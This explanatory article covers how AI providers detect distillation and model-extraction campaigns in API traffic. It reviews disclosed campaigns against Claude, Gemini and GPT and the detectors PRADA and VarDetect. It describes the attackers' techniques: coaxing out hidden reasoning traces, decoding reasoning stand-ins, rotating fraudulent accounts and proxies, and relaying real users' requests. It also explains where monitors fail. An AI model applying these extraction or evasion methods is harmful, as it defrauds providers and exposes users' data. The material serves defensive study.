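# Detecting extraction and distillation campaigns in API traffic

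## What is an extraction campaign, and what can a provider see of it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the model and receives a reply, and the company charges for each token (a fragment of a word) sent or received. The customer can save the replies and, with enough of them, train a different model to imitate the first. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation, and it gives the student part of the teacher's ability.

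Most distillation is unobjectionable. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and few people object as long as the work doesn't lead to a competing product.

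An extraction campaign is organised, large-scale querying of a model to collect training data for another model without the provider's permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses the term "model extraction attacks", and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses "adversarial distillation". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "illicit distillation", which it defines as covert and industrial in scale. A provider can find signs of bulk collection in its traffic, but the requests don't show whether the customer had permission, since a research group and a covert competitor can send the same prompts and save the same replies. The provider has to establish permission separately, which is usually harder than detecting the collection.

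### How a student learns from a teacher

The collector starts with prompts: maths problems, programming tasks, questions from real users. A script sends each one to the teacher and saves the reply next to it, and the collector throws out refusals and answers that are plainly wrong. What remains is a file of pairs, and the collector uses it for supervised fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing model on examples of the behaviour one wants. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's reply made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training software adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

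$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum is small when the student assigns high probability to each token the teacher produced. Repeating the adjustment over the whole file makes the student's replies more like the teacher's. The 2015 method used the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which carry more information than the finished text. API customers mostly get only the text, so distillation today, as Toner describes it, often means prompting one model for text and training another on it.

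An extraction campaign need not collect much text. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an experiment in which a very small student model (360 million parameters) gained 10.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, after fine-tuning on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. Improving a large model across many skills takes far more text. But a useful collection aimed at a narrow skill can be smaller than an ordinary business's API traffic, so a provider cannot find it by volume alone.

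The collector never touches the teacher's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, point out that the money American companies have spent on guarding weights therefore does nothing against distillation. Toner stresses that distillation speeds up or replaces some phases of a developer's own training but cannot steal a whole model.

### What a collector wants

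Final answers are the easiest output to collect, because every paying customer receives them. When the teacher model works as an agent, using outside programs to carry out a task in many steps, the customer also sees its calls to those programs and can train a student model on them too.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, are worth more to a collector than final answers alone. OpenAI explains that they can contain information the final answer leaves out. Anthropic ranks them as the most valuable data for distillation, in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Google and Anthropic show customers a summary instead of the full trace, so a collector who wants more has to prompt the model to reveal the trace or write a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*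 (2026) describes prompts that gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning behind that response.

A third product is the teacher's judgement. The collector has the student write several answers, sends them to the teacher with a marking scheme, and uses the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and feedback. Anthropic saw this in traffic it attributes to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A grading request can have a long prompt and a reply of a few words, the reverse of a request for written-out reasoning, so no single ratio of input to output tokens fits every kind of collection.

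Finally, a campaign can collect tasks. Reinforcement learning needs many problems whose solutions a program can check, and a strong model can write such problems. According to Anthropic, some campaigns sought tens of thousands of unique tasks. The student then practises on the tasks and may never see the teacher's answers.

### Request, account, group

Detection in traffic means watching queries as they arrive and judging whether someone is collecting replies to train another model. A provider can also defend itself by paraphrasing, shortening or poisoning its replies so that a student model learns less from them. After a model is released, an investigator can question it for signs that it was trained on a particular teacher's outputs.

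It is hard to tell from one request whether it is part of an extraction campaign. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences that change outputs, states that a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one from the API's side. This is roughly true of plain questions. For example, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that collectors had used. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of legitimate companies must have written similar prompts.

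When someone is trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning, a single request can look odd. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes prompts that instructed Gemini to keep its "thinking content" strictly in the user's main language, which the group read as an attempt to make the model print its full reasoning. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can check each request for such instructions. But the instructions can also be innocent, since a Korean customer might want the visible summary in Korean. The breadth of the questions, across more than 100,000 prompts, persuaded the group that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in other languages.

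*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because each query is plausible and may carry only a weak signal, which accumulates over a window of requests. A provider can check whether one customer's queries, taken together, look like someone's ordinary work or like material chosen to train another model. This calls for a stateful monitor, a detector that keeps a record of past queries and judges the sequence.

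Operators respond by spreading a campaign's requests across many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 totaled more than 16 million exchanges (one request and its response) over about 24,000 accounts. That averages some 670 exchanges per account, which is very few for a program. Usage surely varied widely between accounts, but many could look unremarkable to a monitor that checks one account at a time. According to Anthropic, the pattern is clearest across the group, when variations of the analyst prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

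### What the provider records

According to OpenAI's documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Account details, usage statistics and billing information belong to a separate category, "system data", which contains no customer content. Khilar's timing method needs only the key (the credential that identifies an account) and the times when a request arrived and its response finished.

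| Level | What a provider can record | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prompt and reply, model chosen, tokens in and out, start and finish times, client software, network address | An attempt to obtain hidden reasoning; a known prompt template |
| Account | The history of all these, plus e-mail address, stated identity and country, payment method | Repetition, narrow focus, steady machine-like volume, a throwaway identity |
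| Group of accounts | Overlaps between accounts in any of the above | One operator behind many names |

A provider can often identify the client software a customer is using, because programs that call an API tend to include recognisable strings in their requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, acting as a provider, checked incoming requests for strings typical of certain coding tools, tagged the users of those tools, and passed selected requests on to Claude.

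These records differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. An operator can rent residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections, and sign up with disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards. Anthropic found all of these in one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Stolen API keys are worse for the provider, because the name and payment history belong to a real company. A client can choose when to send requests but can't falsify the timestamps, which come from the provider's own clock. Timing is weak evidence of purpose, though. Khilar's experiments included a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own keys, and its timing looked exactly like a campaign's.

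### Where the view ends

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic grant these on approval. A classifier can still screen each request as it passes, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's results, so it can count how often an account's requests are flagged. The provider cannot, however, look back at the text of earlier requests. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate every interaction individually, although some risks show only across several interactions or accounts. Under ZDR, the provider can therefore examine content only one request at a time, which is the level at which ordinary-looking collection is hardest to detect.

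OpenAI's remedy is Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The scheme seems better suited to catching a misbehaving user at an honest company than to catching a collector. The customer receives the full alert, so an operator who had obtained such an account would learn what exposed the campaign. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it has in mind, but the announcement does not explain how the system would compare content between customers who hide their connection.

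Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5 model. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company dropped this requirement for Fable 5.1 after business customers objected, and plans a system that stores data in the customer's own cloud. The approval process for zero data retention (ZDR) presumably keeps out most throwaway accounts, but Anthropic lists abuse of ZDR among the ways users linked to states of concern evade its access controls.

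A second limit is that some customers serve users of their own. A company that builds a tutoring app on Claude may send thousands of pupils' questions through one account, each inside the same prompt template, a fixed frame of text into which the app inserts the question. The provider sees a large volume of repetitive traffic that is entirely innocent. The same arrangement can hide a campaign. In relayed traffic, an operator passes on the requests of its own real users and keeps the answers. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of doing this with requests from people who thought they were talking to Kimi. Such prompts contain nothing artificial for a detector to pick up, because real people wrote them about real problems.

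Models also run on other companies' clouds. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on some services, including its own API and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon and Google process it on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, respectively. Anthropic states that data retained on those two services stays with Amazon or Google, even when a model's terms require retention. Anthropic also reports that networks of fraudulent accounts spread their traffic across its API and third-party clouds. Each company then holds part of the campaign's data, and linking the parts depends on what the companies agree to share.

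Proxy resellers sell access to a model through their own pool of accounts, which hides the real customers. One account that Anthropic investigated over a grant application for virus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, with tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Such an account has no single user whose intent a provider could assess. Some resellers also save the exchanges and sell them, and Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought this way. Traffic analysis can at best expose the reseller in such cases, because the buyer of the transcripts never sends a request and the people who wrote the prompts wanted the answers for themselves.

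### Two ways to count mistakes

Because the provider's view is so incomplete, every detector flags some honest customers and misses some collectors. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to a campaign, and a detector flags 15 of those 20 along with 10 honest accounts. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that the detector flags, here 10 out of 980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. So even with a low false positive rate, 40% of the flagged accounts are honest, and that share tends to rise as campaigns become rarer.

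Neither number measures how many accounts the detector missed, which in the example is 5 out of 20. Khilar cites a test of prompt content that had a precision of 94% to 100% but identified only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on whether it counts requests or accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic claims a rate below 0.1% for its defences against distillation, but gave no unit. At 0.1% of requests, an honest customer who sends a thousand requests in a morning could expect about one to be wrongly flagged, while at 0.1% of accounts, only one honest customer in a thousand would be flagged at all.

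## What did the campaigns disclosed so far look like?

Between February and September 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for ten extraction campaigns against their models. Press reports describe an earlier one, from autumn 2024, without figures. Every number in the table comes from the provider, and outsiders cannot see the traffic it is based on. The names in brackets are the developers the provider held responsible.

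| Provider (developer it named) | Period | Volume | Accounts | What the collector wanted | Route of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (possibly DeepSeek) | Autumn 2024 | No figure | No figure | Not stated | OpenAI's API |
| Google (none) | Reported February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts | No figure | Reasoning in languages other than English | Not stated |
| Anthropic (DeepSeek) | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 for three campaigns | Reasoning, grading, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Fraudulent accounts, proxy services |
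| Anthropic (Moonshot) | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Several types of account |
| Anthropic (MiniMax) | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Part of the 24,000 | Agentic coding, tool use | Fraudulent accounts, proxy services |
| Anthropic (Xiaomi) | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Over 1,500 | Improved coding sessions, grading | Proxy services |
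| Anthropic (Alibaba) | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Written-out reasoning on software and long agentic tasks | Two pools of fraudulent accounts |
| Anthropic (Moonshot) | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | Hidden reasoning, answers to its own users' requests | Proxy network |
| Anthropic (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day stretch | Reasoning, grading, new tasks | Rotating fraudulent accounts |
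| Anthropic (DeepSeek) | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | No figure | Hidden reasoning, answers to its own users' requests | Relayed requests; other routes not stated |
| OpenAI (in part, people linked to Moonshot) | July 2026 | 16,000 requests in two days | Over 4,000 users; related cluster of over 15,000 | Hidden reasoning | Partly third-party services |

### Autumn 2024: bulk collection through the API

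Little is public about the earliest case. The Decoder reports that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security team noticed accounts pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft and OpenAI looked into the accounts, which possibly had links to DeepSeek, and blocked them. TechInformed reports that OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. If both reports are right, the unusual traffic may have been visible for months before anyone investigated it as part of a larger effort.

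In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, which TechInformed quotes, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" and of going through third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code for accessing American models.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and list twelve models whose outputs they say it used to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the stated period and long after R1. DeepSeek later released new versions of both models, but that can't explain how it collected from GPT-5 before the release. The advisory is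 therefore better evidence of whom the agencies suspect than of when the collection happened.

### February 2026: the first counts

Google published its figure of over 100,000 prompts on 12 February 2026, in a report about the last quarter of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not give the number of accounts, the campaign's duration or the attacker's name. It says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. If so, it is a little odd that the campaign reached 100,000 prompts. Google may have let the requests continue while making the replies less useful, since it mentions defences that can degrade a student model's performance. The group also says it had seen frequent extraction attempts by companies and researchers worldwide, so this campaign is one of an unknown number.

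Eleven days later Anthropic described three campaigns. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language models, was responsible for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for about 1%. Yet Anthropic describes the clearest coordination between accounts in DeepSeek's campaign. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this for load balancing, which means dividing work among many channels so that none becomes a bottleneck. Besides the reasoning and grading requests, the accounts asked Claude to produce harmless versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train a model to avoid such subjects.

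Moonshot ran a more varied campaign through hundreds of accounts of several types, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation. Its requests covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and the development of agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later narrowed its requests and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That speed suggests that someone controlled the accounts from one place. Many honest customers also want the newest model on the first day, but thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to move half of their combined traffic overnight.

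Anthropic's February figures don't include the campaigns' start or end dates, so nobody can calculate a daily rate. Anthropic gave a combined total of about 24,000 accounts and attributed only hundreds of them to Moonshot, so most must have served the other two. It also mentions one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If that network makes up much of the 24,000, many of the accounts also carried traffic unrelated to distillation.

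### Summer 2026: from millions to hundreds of millions

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The reported volume was 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

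New traffic alone cannot explain the difference. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, another 123 million would take about 41 days, but only five weeks separate Ofonagoro's report from the end of July. So the June figure must have left out exchanges that had already taken place. Either Anthropic had stopped counting well before the accusation became public, or it connected more accounts to Alibaba afterwards. A provider's first figure for an ongoing campaign is probably best read as a minimum.

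Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer, and then converted the replies into supervised fine-tuning data. Anthropic says the data went into three successive versions of Qwen. When Anthropic banned the first large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so a single pool of accounts can serve more than one campaign.

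Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese labs, including the three it reported in February. It gives counts for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks in July, a rate that would have matched its entire count from February in just over four hours. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, because Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers since February.

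#### Requests from real users

In ten days of the summer traffic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from its Kimi customers through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. They make up a little over 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot from May to July. The report does not specify how many of the rest were relayed requests and how many were prompts written to collect responses.

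DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users of coding tools, and these requests contained material from the users' real work. One came from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency, and it exposed live credentials for a government database. Another user was building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau.

Xiaomi's own MiMo models answered its users, and Xiaomi saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Claude rebuilt the sessions' programming environments, cleaned up long conversations, wrote both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of answers. Most of the replay began just as a free trial of a MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather material. A company can replay saved sessions at any hour and pace, whereas a relay has to follow its users' working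 hours because they are waiting for answers.

#### Reasoning sent back for cleaning

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, made heavy use of a small number of accounts. Over ten days in June, it rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, then sent the captured traces back to Claude to be cleaned for training its GLM models. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in those ten days and says most of them were for cleaning, but it counted only 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning stage. These figures are consistent only if the smaller one covers something narrower, perhaps one step of a longer procedure. Either way, Zhipu used a large part of the volume to process data it had already collected.

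In a later campaign, Zhipu sought skills in finding and exploiting software flaws. It built practice problems from public vulnerability data and first tried to get solutions from Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse made that difficult, so Zhipu sent the problems to another American company's model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. As a result, Anthropic's traffic included grading requests from an extraction campaign that mainly targeted a competitor.

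#### Bought transcripts and a reseller of one's own

Anthropic gives no counts for two of the seven labs, one of which is SenseTime. SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that sat between users and Claude and logged the traffic. SenseTime also sent Claude its own requests, but Anthropic describes these as engineering work in which Claude wrote the distillation software, launched the training runs and monitored them.

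The other is MiniMax. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this selection that MiniMax built the service to harvest its customers' exchanges, but doesn't report how many MiniMax saved.

### July 2026: a small campaign against OpenAI

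OpenAI published its case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it jumped to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI says it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

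OpenAI and Anthropic counted different things. OpenAI's sixteen thousand requests are only those that matched a particular extraction pattern on two days, whereas Anthropic reports all the exchanges it attributes to a developer over weeks or months. OpenAI's total would be less than ten minutes of Alibaba's traffic at its peak, but the users in OpenAI's cluster may have sent many other requests that it doesn't include.

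OpenAI attributes a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but it is also unsure whether the other operators were part of the same campaign. Some of the earliest activity could conceivably have been research, because independent security researchers were testing related weaknesses in early July (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

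Campaigns continued after the July case. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* summarises a post of 20 November in which OpenAI said it was acting every week against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in such campaigns. Accounts are again a different unit from requests, and an operator who replaces banned accounts can raise the weekly number without collecting any more data.

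### What changed over the two years

The operators came to treat accounts as disposable. In autumn 2024, according to press accounts, Microsoft and OpenAI could block a set of suspicious accounts. By February 2026, Anthropic found that a new account replaced each one it banned, within hours according to Just Security. By that summer, Alibaba had a second pool of accounts to fall back on. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, operators use central systems that send each request by whichever route has capacity left: a provider's API, a cloud company, or an aggregator that offers many models. The routes include premium subscriptions, which the operators buy in bulk and share among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route, the agencies say, the traffic automatically switches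 to another.

The collectors also shifted from answers to hidden reasoning, though the campaign Google disclosed and DeepSeek's campaign in the first Anthropic report already sought reasoning. DeepSeek was then asking Claude to write a plausible line of thought for a finished answer. By the summer, Moonshot and DeepSeek were recovering the reasoning Claude had actually produced.

They could do this because providers need to carry the hidden trace from one request to the next, so the customer's program receives a coded stand-in for the trace and returns it with its next request. Anthropic says the two companies saved these stand-ins and, in new conversations, induced Claude to turn them back into text. OpenAI saw attempts of the same kind in July and stresses that nobody broke its encryption. The researchers mentioned by Tom's Hardware showed that the weakness existed at OpenAI, Anthropic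 and Google, and could no longer exploit it after the three companies acknowledged their report.

A change of method like this appears in traffic as varied trials followed by uniform bulk collection. One lab that Anthropic does not name sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the lab then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. OpenAI's July case, with three weeks of low volume before two days of spikes, would fit this pattern if a single operator was behind it.

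All the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted models that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic has seen no attempts against its most restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

### What is missing from the counts

None of the three companies says what share of its total traffic the campaigns made up. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba's accounts stood out at three million exchanges in a day, nor can they estimate a detector's precision.

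The counts are also a poor guide to how much usable training data anyone obtained. OpenAI describes its 16,000 requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware points out that the company gave no success rate and did not name the models involved. Anthropic counts exchanges it observed, which may include refusals and replies that were summarised or useless. OpenAI later tested its defences in the laboratory and reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54% of attempts, on average, against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. It released that model only after the July campaign, so the figure shows that such attacks could work well, but not how well the July operators did.

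Even successful exchanges can represent different amounts of work. An agent repairing software may need dozens of exchanges for one task, so MiniMax's 13 million could represent far fewer tasks, while each of Google's 100,000 prompts may have been a complete question. The agencies count differently, reporting "billions of tokens" over "millions" of requests for six companies together since late 2024. This is much vaguer than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic reports for Alibaba alone.

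In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse StepFun, another Chinese developer, of distilling several Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026, but none of the ten published counts covers StepFun. In July, a White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable for its Kimi K3 model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026), and the agencies repeated the claim in September. Moonshot denies that K3 came from distillation. In its September report, Anthropic gives no Fable count for Moonshot and says that the vast majority of the requests in the ten-day relay went to Opus.

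All the developers that providers named in these campaigns are Chinese, although Google reports attempts from companies everywhere. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it can ban a Chinese lab's accounts without first proving anything about training. It can't do that with an American competitor that holds a valid account. One American case became public when Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

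## Can one account's query statistics give extraction away?

Between 2017 and 2021, before the campaigns against Claude and GPT, several groups built stateful monitors to detect extraction in a stream of queries. They designed these monitors for classifiers, models that take an image or a row of a table and return one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a picture. An attacker can copy a classifier by training a substitute on the labels it returns.

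Most of these researchers assumed that the attacker had few real inputs of the right kind. Someone copying a road-sign classifier, for example, might have only a few hundred photographs of road signs, and would have to alter them or send pictures of other things to make enough queries. Most of the monitors look for signs of this shortage. They also treat each account as a separate customer, which was a reasonable simplification at the time but is now the weakest part of the design.

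### What could this customer have learned?

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service), tried to measure how much of a model a customer could already rebuild. They worked with decision trees, which sort an input through a series of simple tests until it reaches a leaf, an end point that carries a label. Their monitor trains a surrogate tree on each customer's queries and the model's answers, then evaluates it on a validation set of labelled data that the model's owner supplies.

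The score is the surrogate tree's information gain. The labels in the validation set $S$ have an entropy $H(S)$, which is high when the labels are mixed and zero when they are all the same. A tree $T$ divides the set among its leaves into groups $S_l$, and the better the tree, the purer the groups:

$$IG(S,T) = H(S) - \sum_{l} \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\, H(S_l)$$

The customer's "extraction status" is the surrogate tree's gain as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree. If the validation set holds 50 important and 50 unimportant e-mails, its entropy is 1 bit. Say the owner's tree sorts them into one group with 48 important and 2 unimportant e-mails and another with the reverse, a gain of 0.76 bits. The surrogate tree, trained on one customer's queries, sorts them into groups of 40 to 10 and 10 to 40, a gain of 0.28 bits. This customer's status is then 37%. The monitor warns the owner once the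 status passes a threshold the owner has chosen.

Another version uses less computation and trains no trees. For each leaf, it records the lowest and highest value of every feature the customer has sent. These ranges define a box in the input space, and the method calculates how much of each class's region the boxes cover. Either version can pool the queries of several customers. In one experiment, ten customers attacked the same model at once. After 1,000 queries each, a single customer had an extraction status of 28%, three together had 51%, and five together had 69%.

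Unlike later methods, this one needs no theory of how an attacker chooses queries. Kesarwani and colleagues tested it on attackers who used either random queries or a known method for tracing the tree's branches. The extraction status and the accuracy of the attacker's copy mostly rose together. The study included no simulated honest customers, so it has neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. Both rates could be poor in practice, because the status shows only that a customer could rebuild the model, which is true of anyone who has used it enough, and an honest customer with varied data can also cover much of the input space.

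### PRADA: how far apart are the queries?

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) made this objection to the earlier work in *PRADA*. Their monitor ignores what the customer might have learned and examines how successive queries relate to each other. The distances between pairs of random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and they expected the distances between an honest customer's images to behave similarly. An attacker who manufactures images moves each one away from an existing image by a step of a chosen size, so certain distances turn up far too often.

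PRADA keeps a separate record for each customer and works as follows.

1. The customer sends an image, and the classifier assigns it a class, say "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new image to each stored image of the same predicted class from the same customer, and keeps only the smallest. For pictures, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
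3. This smallest distance goes into a list, $D$. The image itself joins the stored set only if the distance exceeds a threshold for its class, so near-copies don't fill up the memory.
4. When $D$ holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest.
5. If the test's result, $W$, is below a chosen alarm threshold $\delta$, PRADA reports an attack.

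The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how closely a list of numbers follows a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(w_1 d_{(1)} + \dots + w_n d_{(n)}\right)^2}{(d_1 - \bar{d})^2 + \dots + (d_n - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the distances, $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the $w_i$ are fixed weights that depend on where the $i$-th smallest of $n$ values from a bell curve usually falls. $W$ is close to 1 for a bell-shaped list and lower for anything else. Two invented streams show the difference, though each has only ten distances, far fewer than PRADA requires.

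| Customer | Distances in order of arrival | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1, 7.4, 5.2, 6.8, 8.9, 7.0, 4.3, 7.9, 6.5, 5.9 | 0.997 |
| B | 6.4, 7.8, 5.5, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.67 |

Customer A sends photographs as they come in. Customer B sends three real photographs and then altered copies of them, each about 2.0 away from its original. With $\delta$ at 0.95, PRADA would flag only B. None of B's images looks suspicious by itself, and the alarm is entirely due to the cluster of distances around 2.0.

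Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German road signs. They simulated 30 honest customers with 6,000 images each, and replayed two published attacks and two of their own. On the digit classifier, PRADA raised no false alarms and detected the two attacks that start from real images after 120 to 140 of their roughly 100,000 planned queries. Those attacks had sent their first altered image after 100 queries. PRADA needed 5,560 queries to detect an attack that starts from random noise, but that attack barely works.

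Attacks were harder to detect on road signs. With $\delta$ at 0.87 there were no false alarms, but PRADA missed one of the four attacks because its large steps produced the same spread of distances as real photographs. Raising $\delta$ to 0.94 caught all four, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes honest customers such as self-driving cars, which photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 series of 30 pictures each. Pictures within a series are very similar, so the distances bunch together much as they do in an attack, and at 0.94 the series set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA perhaps cannot be deployed reliably in every setting.

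Juuti and colleagues calculated the 0.1% false alarm rate by splitting each honest customer's queries into chunks of 50 and counting the chunks that contained an alarm. A customer who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 chunks, so if false alarms occurred at random, about 11% of such customers would trigger at least one.

### Comparing a customer with known data

PRADA needs honest customers' data only to set its alarm threshold. Several later monitors compare each customer's queries directly with a reference, usually the model's training data.

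Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, built a monitor called VarDetect. It passes every image through an encoder, a network that condenses the image into 32 numbers, which they can treat as a position on a map. They trained the encoder to put the provider's training images in one region of this map and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect then compares the positions of a customer's last 100 images with those of the training images, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

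$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The function $k$ gives a high value to two points close together, and the bars stand for averages over all pairs. When both sets come from the same source, a customer's image is about as similar to the training images as it is to the customer's other images, so the three terms roughly cancel. The result grows as the sources differ more, and VarDetect raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

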